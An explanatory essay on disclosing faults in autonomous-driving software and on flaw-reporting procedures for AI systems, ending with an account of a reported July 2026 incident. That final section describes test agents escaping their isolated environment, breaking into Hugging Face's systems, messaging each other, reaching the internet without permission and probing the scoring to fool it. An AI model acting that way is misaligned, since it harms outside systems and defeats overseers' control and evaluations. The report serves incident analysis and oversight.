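PlanFuzz found nine vulnerabilities, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware. Eight of them can keep the car from ever reaching its destination, in most cases because it stops and never starts again. The ninth causes an emergency stop. The seven in Apollo were also present in version 6.0, the latest at the time. PlanFuzz also checked one of the Autoware vulnerabilities with a real car, which a person drove for safety. Given the recorded sensor data, Autoware produced a decision to stop in every frame.

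These faults can cause trouble without an attacker. Qi Alfred Chen, one of the researchers, said that the vehicles can't tell an object left by accident from one put there on purpose (UC Irvine, 2022). Wan and colleagues also mention a Waymo car that got stuck near traffic cones for more than ten minutes, while help from remote operators made things worse. The researchers suspect a planning fault, because the car's display showed the objects correctly, but they could not confirm it. In the comparison, *r* is therefore above zero, and misuse would add to it.

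One of the nine looks like a simple coding mistake. The other eight come from safety margins and similar settings that are too cautious in some situations. Baidu could shrink a margin in an afternoon, but the car might then pass too close to a cyclist. The researchers suggest margins that change with the car's speed, but say these would be hard to design well. A 90-day deadline is therefore reasonable for the coding mistake and probably too short for the rest. If a repair takes a year whether or not the fault is public, publishing the fault leads to more misuse without speeding up the repair.

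The researchers published their code, demonstration videos and a detailed analysis of each vulnerability. Neither the main text of the paper nor the university's announcement mentions a report to Baidu or to Autoware's developers. The researchers may well have sent reports, but there is no published reply to judge.

Publishing in such detail can reasonably be defended, because reviewers need it to check the claims, and a capable attacker could read the settings in the code anyway, since the driving software is open. But the paper also saves most of the work for less capable attackers, who could not find the settings in the code themselves. The researchers could have published the tool and the types of failure first, and the exact conditions after a deadline.

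Another team at the same university did contact makers, after finding that misleading patterns on the road surface could cause a lane-centring system to steer out of its lane. According to UC Irvine, the team told 13 companies that develop such systems, and ten replied and began investigations. That is a good response, but the investigations may not have led to fixes, and the three companies that didn't reply may have been the ones that most needed the warning.

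### PaniCar: a safety fault in a security inbox

The same fault can cause accidents by chance and let an attacker cause them deliberately. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) studied how flashing emergency lights affect the software that detects vehicles in camera images. Sixteen crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles prompted the study. Investigators had named distracted drivers as a primary cause, but the technical causes remained unexplained.

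In one test, the researchers filmed a parked car for 30 seconds with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. The parked car's emergency lights were off for the first half and on for the second. The researchers ran common detection programs on the film. With the lights off, the programs detected the car with a steady confidence of more than 90%. With the lights on, the confidence of three of them fluctuated and at times fell below 40%. A program stops reporting the car if its confidence drops below a set threshold. The effect was strongest in the dark.

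The researchers had no access to Tesla's detection software, so they tested other programs on Tesla's pictures. They say their explanation may not explain the 16 crashes. A maker could therefore reasonably ask for more evidence before it changes anything, but only the maker can run the test that would settle the question.

Feldman and colleagues reported their findings to NHTSA, Tesla, a second carmaker they call "manufacturer C", and the makers of five simpler driver assistance devices. NHTSA replied that it knew some systems had not responded properly to emergency lights. Tesla thanked them but wrote that adversarial changes to the environment were "outside the scope of our bug bounty program". The paper reports no answers from the other six companies.

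The researchers had described both an accident and an attack, and Tesla's reply addressed only the attack. The reply is fair for an attack, since a bounty programme has to limit what it covers. But a police car with its lights on is one of the things a driver assistance system most needs to detect, not an adversarial change to the environment. A company that takes reports of hacking in one place and customer complaints in another may have nobody responsible for receiving an outsider's report of an ordinary driving fault.

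Differences in payment widen this gap. Park and Yun earned $35,000 for four vulnerabilities in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser (*Agentic Fuzzing*, 2026). Someone who shows that a car overlooks a fire engine at night may receive only thanks.

Publication was easier to justify here than for PlanFuzz. The crashes were already public, the dangerous situation arises on ordinary roads every night, and drivers can act on the warning by taking over when they see flashing lights. To help makers, the researchers also published more than 40,000 images of emergency vehicles and described an add-on that raised the average confidence of two detection programs by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. They named Tesla but not manufacturer C, so drivers of manufacturer C's cars could not tell that the warning applied to them too.

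### Sorting reports by the harm they could do

Researchers do not have to treat all their findings alike. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAROL*, used a new fuzzing tool to find 120 defects in five ordinary programs, none of them driving software. They sorted each defect by the worst outcome that they had seen in any run, and did so before they reported it:

- In 73 cases, the program only crashed. The researchers posted 42 of these on public trackers, with files that reproduce the crash. They held back the other 31 because one company had asked them in writing to coordinate publication.
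- In 47 cases, the defect corrupted memory or leaked information, which an attacker might be able to exploit. They reported these only through private security channels.

They published the program, the version and the type of weakness for all 120 defects. When they finished the paper, no maker had fixed any of the defects, public or private. Without the dates of the reports, we can't tell much from this about whether publicity works, because the makers may have had only a few weeks to respond.

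The weak point in Liu and colleagues' plan is the rule for releasing the 47 files. They will publish the files once the maker has shipped a fix or said it will not act. If the maker does neither, the files stay private permanently. A company that dislikes publicity therefore does best to say nothing, whereas ASRG's timetable leads to publication even if the company stays silent.

The sorting itself would suit driving well, with two changes. The important question is whether a stranger could trigger the fault on purpose, and the researcher should also ask whether a warning would help people on the road. The result might look like this:

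| Type of case | Whom to tell first | What to publish at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary traffic triggers the fault, and nobody could easily provoke it | Maker and public together | The whole case |
| Ordinary traffic triggers it, but someone could also provoke it | Maker and regulator, with a deadline | A warning about the situation, without the exact conditions |
| Almost only a deliberate act triggers it | Maker or a coordinator, with a deadline | That a report exists, and when the deadline ends |

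PaniCar belongs in the second row, and so do the PlanFuzz vulnerabilities that can arise by chance. The third row follows a practice that Project Zero began in July 2025. About a week after reporting a flaw, Project Zero names the company, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details. The public then knows that the maker has been warned, which puts some pressure on the maker and gives attackers very little help.

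Some cases will be hard to sort. A car that stops for no reason is a nuisance in a side street but a serious danger on a motorway, and a researcher who has seen it happen only in a side street may choose the wrong row. Liu and colleagues' rule of going by the worst outcome helps only if somebody has looked for bad outcomes.

### Legal risk

Telling the maker first also gives it time to take legal action. Kohno and colleagues mention a lawsuit that kept a paper out of the USENIX Security conference in 2013 and delayed its publication until 2015. The paper described weaknesses in a chip meant to stop thieves from starting a car's engine. The researchers had told the chip's manufacturer months before Volkswagen obtained an injunction from the High Court in London.

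The legal risk depends mainly on how someone obtained the evidence. Filming a robotaxi from the pavement is legal in most places, and the licences of Apollo and Autoware allow anyone to run the code. Extracting closed software from a car is riskier. US copyright law forbids people to break the digital locks on software, but since 2016 an exemption has covered good-faith security research on cars. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for such research under the main computer-crime law. A company can still sue, and defending against even a weak lawsuit can cost more than a doctoral student earns in a year.

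A coordinator can only partly protect researchers. ASRG promises not to take legal action against people who follow its policy, but it cannot make that promise on behalf of carmakers. It also accepts anonymous reports, which may be more useful to someone afraid of being sued.

In China, the law limits the choice between full and coordinated disclosure. Rules that took effect in September 2021 bar people from publishing a security flaw in a network product before the maker offers a remedy, unless they have first consulted the maker and informed the authorities. They also restrict sending unpublished details abroad to anyone but the maker. A planner's error at a yellow light may not count as a security flaw, but a researcher in Beijing who finds a vulnerability in Apollo would still be wise to ask a lawyer before posting it.

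### When the maker will not fix it

Those who set a deadline assume that the maker can and will eventually repair the fault. The maker may not, because it disagrees that there is a fault, because every repair would make the car worse in other ways, or because it has gone out of business.

Kohno and colleagues discuss an extreme case in which researchers find a vulnerability in a medical implant whose maker no longer exists, so nobody can patch it. The case assumes that nobody will ever exploit the vulnerability. If the researchers publish, some frightened patients may have the implant removed and lose its benefits. Someone who judges by outcomes would therefore stay silent, while someone who puts rights first would publish because patients are entitled to know about the devices in their bodies. Kohno and colleagues do not choose between the two, but they want researchers to notice which kind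 of argument they are using.

With cars, the two views conflict less often. If an ordinary driving fault will never be repaired, only warnings can reduce the harm it keeps causing. Owners can switch off a driver assistance system far more easily than patients can have an implant removed. Outcomes and rights then both favour publication. An exception would be a system that prevents more crashes than it causes, such as automatic emergency braking with a rare fault. Owners who switched it off in alarm would be less safe, so publishers would have to state in the warning how rare the fault is.

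The choice is hardest when the maker refuses to repair a vulnerability that rarely causes harm by chance. Publishing the details would lead to misuse that no repair would end. Keeping quiet would leave passengers and pedestrians exposed to a danger they don't know about. A researcher can avoid part of the dilemma by giving the full details to a regulator such as NHTSA, which can order a recall, and telling the public only what kind of failure to expect. If the regulator doesn't act either, the researcher has to decide whether publishing the details could still persuade someone able to stop the cars, or would only help people who want to misuse the vulnerability.

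## How does this compare with flaw reporting for other AI systems?

A chatbot can give dangerous advice, and a robotaxi can pass a stopped school bus, even when nobody has attacked the system and its code contains no mistakes. Procedures from computer security therefore fit neither case very well. Since 2024, researchers have proposed new procedures for AI systems in general, and one group has built a common form for flaw reports, which are structured accounts of an AI system's failure sent to its developer, a coordinator or a public register. Driving violations fit this form only roughly, because it has no fields for most of what happens on a road.

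### Flaws without attackers

The non-profit MITRE runs the CVE list, a catalogue of publicly known security holes in software. The list covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. It doesn't cover a chatbot that tells a patient the wrong dose in reply to an honest question, or the Waymo car's traffic violation in Atlanta.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed the wider term "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits. A flaw may come from the training data, and fixing it may mean retraining the model or changing the uses the developer offers it for.

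The wider term makes it harder to decide what counts as a flaw, because everyone expects trained models to make some mistakes. In an example from Cattell and colleagues, a report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, but a simple method for getting any email past it is worth reporting. Other outputs are unacceptable even once. Most flaws fall between these extremes, so someone has to decide case by case how many bad outputs amount to a flaw.

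Driving violations vary in the same way. The law does not let a driver pass even one stopped school bus in a thousand, so a single case is enough to show a flaw. Hesitating once at a green light is much more like missing a single spam email.

### The proposals of 2024 and 2025

Cattell and colleagues' procedure starts with the model card, the developer's description of a model's purpose, expected performance and known limits. Someone who finds a flaw submits sample inputs and outputs and argues that they contradict the card. The developer checks first whether the samples show what the reporter claims, and then whether the card rules out such behaviour. If the developer rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel.

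Suppose a developer promises, on the card for its malware detector, that the program will miss no more than 10% of malicious files. One missed file wouldn't show that the developer had broken this promise. A reporter who tests 1,000 malicious files and finds that the program misses 300 has a good case, unless they picked files they knew it would miss. The developer could respond with its figures for all its customers, which it could show to the panel without publishing them.

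Such a panel could have checked Waymo's claim that its updated cars stop for school buses more reliably than human drivers do. It could have examined the company's unpublished figures and announced only whether the claim was right.

The procedure's weak point is that the developer writes the card and can therefore avoid reports by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause, which makes a use reportable once enough people adopt it, even if the developer never intended it. Traffic law is a better standard in this respect because the state writes it, so a robotaxi company cannot remove rules from it.

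Under the proposal, the developer also keeps the samples from each accepted report after a repair and tests later versions on them, much as a carmaker would use a violation case as a regression test.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) report in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that hundreds of testers then tried out the procedure at DEF CON, a hackers' conference. They received detailed model cards and wrote statistically sound reports, and a panel settled disputes. In 2025, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues drew on that experience in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which set out the infrastructure and good practice for flaw disclosure by third parties, people whom the developer neither employs nor hires. Third parties are more numerous than a company's own testers, know about more kinds of use and have less reason to overlook a problem.

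They also run a legal risk, and all these proposals call for protecting them. Cattell and colleagues consider this protection essential, and warn that researchers who need a developer's permission lose some of their independence. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends extending safe harbour, a promise to protect people who follow agreed rules, to those who test AI systems by attacking them in good faith. The case for protection is stronger for chatbots than for robotaxis. Anyone can film a car from the pavement, but someone testing a chatbot usually needs an account, which the company can close, and has to accept terms of use that may forbid the test.

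### What developers have adopted

Developers have mostly adopted bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Google pays for reports of some attacks on its AI products, such as those that extract a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Microsoft also has an AI bounty, and OpenAI's covers security flaws in ChatGPT and in the interface that programmers use. These three programmes date from 2023, so the later proposals cannot have inspired them. Anthropic's bounty for model safety is open only to invited researchers.

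Most of the bounties cover security much better than other flaws. Harmful content and misuse are often outside their scope, and developers send such reports to separate channels. Google's programme defines four types of prompt attack and accepts reports of three. Tesla similarly told the PaniCar researchers that changes to the environment were outside its bounty programme.

No developer in these sources has adopted the independent panel as Cattell and colleagues designed it. The closest equivalent is the appeal or mediation process at Bugcrowd and HackerOne, the platforms that handle reports for OpenAI and Anthropic. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

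### Twelve ways to report a flaw

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. Four belong to AI developers (OpenAI has two), and the others belong to security coordinators, public registers and similar bodies. Three of the 12 allow anonymous reports, nine have a route to public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. The table shows five of the systems, with FLARE-AI, the researchers' own form, in the last row.

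| Form | What it accepts | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |
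| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents in any system | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | All of these, in any system | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

A seven-field form takes little effort to complete, but the engineer who receives it may have to write back for the version number. A 53-field form collects more of the information the engineer needs, but reporters may not finish it. Even among the long forms, only CERT's and Google's include a question about whether the reporter has made the flaw public or is about to. Recipients said they need to know this when they decide what to handle first.

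The registers have a different purpose from the developers' inboxes. The AI Incident Database collects news stories about harm from AI systems, and the AI Vulnerability Database catalogues failures that people submit. Both help show whether a type of failure keeps happening. But a register built from news stories can include only what journalists noticed, and Cattell and colleagues point out that these registers give developers no way to rebut an entry.

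Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics and nine people from AI developers. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted detail. Many AI researchers did not know which reporting channels existed or which one applied to a given flaw. When a flaw affected several developers, the researcher had to fill in a separate form for each.

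None of the experts is from a carmaker, a robotaxi company or a road-safety regulator, although one works for Google, Waymo's sister company. The proposals and the survey also come from overlapping groups. Ghosh, who works at Hugging Face, is an author of the 2024 proposal, the 2026 survey and the announcement of FLARE-AI. Agreement among these three documents is therefore weaker support than agreement among three independent studies would be.

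### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes to the last question, FLARE-AI stops the report and directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

The other two answers sort the report into one of four types: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. The form then shows only the questions that apply to that type. Six fields are required, and a reporter who knows more can fill in up to 30.

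The experts' comments changed many details of the form. The heading "Policy violations" became "Potential policy violations" after someone pointed out that the original sounded as if the reporter were confessing to something. The researchers also added an "unknown" option for the model, and separate ratings of how serious the flaw is for an individual and for society.

FLARE-AI turns the reporter's answers into a file that other computers can read. It suggests recipients based on the systems and harms the reporter selected, and the reporter chooses among them. A report about a flaw in two companies' chatbots could go to both companies, to CERT and to the AI Incident Database without the reporter having to fill in four forms. The reporter can also download the file instead. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy on its server, where a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers.

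Most of this delivery is still only planned. When Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026, they called it a demo and said it delivered reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had already found. Those tests improved the form, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

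### One school-bus violation in the form

Applying FLARE-AI to a robotaxi helps show what a driving case needs that an ordinary flaw report leaves out. It is not a fair test of FLARE-AI's quality, because FLARE-AI was designed for general-purpose systems such as chatbots. The table shows how a bystander might have reported the violation in Atlanta.

| Field | Entry | How well it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
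| Has harm already occurred? | No | Badly: the violation becomes a "hazard" |
| Could someone with bad intent use it? | No, on present evidence | Well |
| System and version | Waymo's driving system, version unknown | Partly: only Waymo knows the version |
| Date | 22 September 2025 | Well |
| Description | The car stopped, then drove round the front of a school bus whose red lights were flashing and whose arms were out | Well, as free text |
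| Potential policy violation | Georgia's school-bus law | Partly: the form suggests companies' own terms of use |
| People affected | Children leaving the bus | Well |
| Severity | High for a child, and high for society because the whole fleet runs the same software | Well |
| Geographic context | Atlanta, Georgia | Partly: a city is enough to find the right law, but not the right junction |
| Steps to reproduce | None | Badly: a bystander cannot restage the scene |
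| Evidence | The video, with a description | Well |
| Public disclosure | Video on television | Well |

The first row matters most. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation. If a traffic law counts as a policy, an illegal pass is an incident even if nobody is hurt. But the form asks only about harm, so a car that actually drove past children would go into the same category as a danger that someone had only predicted. Adding the question "Has the system already broken a law or a safety rule?" would solve this.

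Many details of the drive have no field of their own:

- the car's lane, direction and speed, and its distance from the bus and the children
- when the red lights came on and when the arms went out
- the road layout, the weather and the light
- whether the software, a safety driver or a remote operator was in control, and whether a remote assistant had advised the software
- the exact rule used to judge the car, in a form that a computer can check

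A reporter can put all this in the description or upload it as a file, and an engineer at Waymo could read it. But a computer could not easily search a thousand such reports for every case where a car passed a bus from the front in the rain. Because FLARE-AI is open source, someone could write a driving version with these fields and a place for a scenario file. The researchers say that people who adopt the form can add their own types of failure.

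Getting reports to the right organisations would also take work. Longpre and colleagues name partners such as AI developers, security bodies and incident registers, but no robotaxi company or road-safety regulator. They also say that FLARE-AI does not format reports for particular regulators, so a parent in Atlanta would have done better to use NHTSA's complaint form.

### What carries over to driving

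Version numbers matter as much for chatbots as for self-driving cars. "Claude" can mean several models, each with its own versions and settings, and people use them through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need all these details to fix a flaw, but most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name. Like someone with a video of a Waymo car, users of a closed system often cannot see its version, and they cannot reproduce a flaw once the developer has fixed it.

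Instructions for reproducing a flaw are also useful for other AI systems, and they are much easier to try out with a chatbot than with a car. Suppose a chatbot answers a particular question dangerously one time in 100. Someone who asks it 300 times has about a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95). That may take a few minutes, and the reporter can then state a rate, as with a violation in a simulator. To do the same on the street, the reporter would have to wait for 300 school buses, and the maker would still need to respond to a single violation.

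The comparison with other AI systems holds only in part for flaws that several products share. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* warns that a flaw in one model could recur in dozens of products built on the same technology. The university has an interest in the problem because it helped develop FLARE-AI, but the warning is sound, since an attack that works on one company's chatbot often works on another's. For this reason, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends a system in which organisations subscribe to tags. Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3", the name of one of its models.

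In driving, a tag naming the software would help companies that build on Apollo or Autoware, since they may all have inherited the same fault. Waymo and Tesla write their own software, so a tag naming the situation, such as "stopped school bus", would be more useful to them.

Location matters far less for chatbots than for self-driving software. A chatbot's developer may want to know which country a user is in, because the law differs, but the chatbot's answer rarely depends on which street the user is on. A driving fault may appear at only one junction, which may have been the case with Tesla's trouble with a red light in Joppa, Maryland.

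The largest difference is recall law, since no American law makes a chatbot's developer publish anything like a carmaker's recall report. The European Union's AI Act will require companies to report serious incidents with high-risk systems to the authorities, but reporting a fault to the authorities does not make it public. Outsiders who report chatbot flaws therefore depend more on the developer's goodwill, which helps explain why AI researchers have put so much effort into forms and panels.

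### When OpenAI published its own failure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before either company knew who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the break-in on 20 July and announced the link the next day.

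OpenAI's first notice (OpenAI, 2026) was a web page, which the company later updated with the names of its outside advisers and investigators. OpenAI published two longer accounts on 26 August, after a talk at a security conference on 5 August. The OpenAI technical report covers the events, the safeguards that failed and the planned changes. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) summarises the report for a wider audience and includes some of the agents' reasoning and messages.

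OpenAI admits in both accounts that early signs should or could have led to a faster response. Its handling of two problems shows why flaw reporting has to cover more than security. In early July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had exploited a security hole in a program made by another company, JFrog. They reported it to JFrog on 6 July, the day after their investigation began. A different team had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but that warning stalled inside the company, and the leaders who handled the July problem did not realise how important the messages were. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must pass on such concerns and who can stop a test.

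Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the technical report omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents and contains no code. She found it less technical than Hugging Face's own account of 29 July, which includes code and evidence from its systems. Outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly because they lack both the instructions and the model that did most of the damage, an internal one that OpenAI did not plan to release.

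OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings. It also let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research investigate. Their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), is the more valuable check because they published their own conclusions and took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for their analysis.

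Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted. OpenAI twice invited them back after they pointed out questions and gaps in the data, so the outside check improved the evidence as well as the account. The investigators could not read all of this material themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

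The report also corrected a common account of the break-in, which many people, including journalists, had described as an attempt to steal the test answers. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. In its summary, OpenAI still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver, though it also describes the agents' strong focus on the scoring.

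METR openly states the limits of its check. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the signs from May. OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were also out of scope. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not confirm its claims. OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's text, and allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. METR says its report omits nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders influenced its judgement while drafting.

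Waymo had to file its school-bus recall report on a regulator's terms, while OpenAI chose what to publish. But OpenAI explained the causes at far greater length, and it let outsiders study the raw records and publish what they found. Waymo could do the same with its logs of the school-bus violations. To protect its secrets, it could have outside investigators examine the logs at its offices and agree on redactions, as METR did.

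After the Hugging Face incident, METR called on AI companies to log misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to carry out, or at least review, those investigations. For driving, the NTSB already investigates a few cases, with legal powers that METR lacks. A robotaxi company that followed METR's advice would also keep a list of every violation its own monitoring detected and let outsiders choose which ones to examine.
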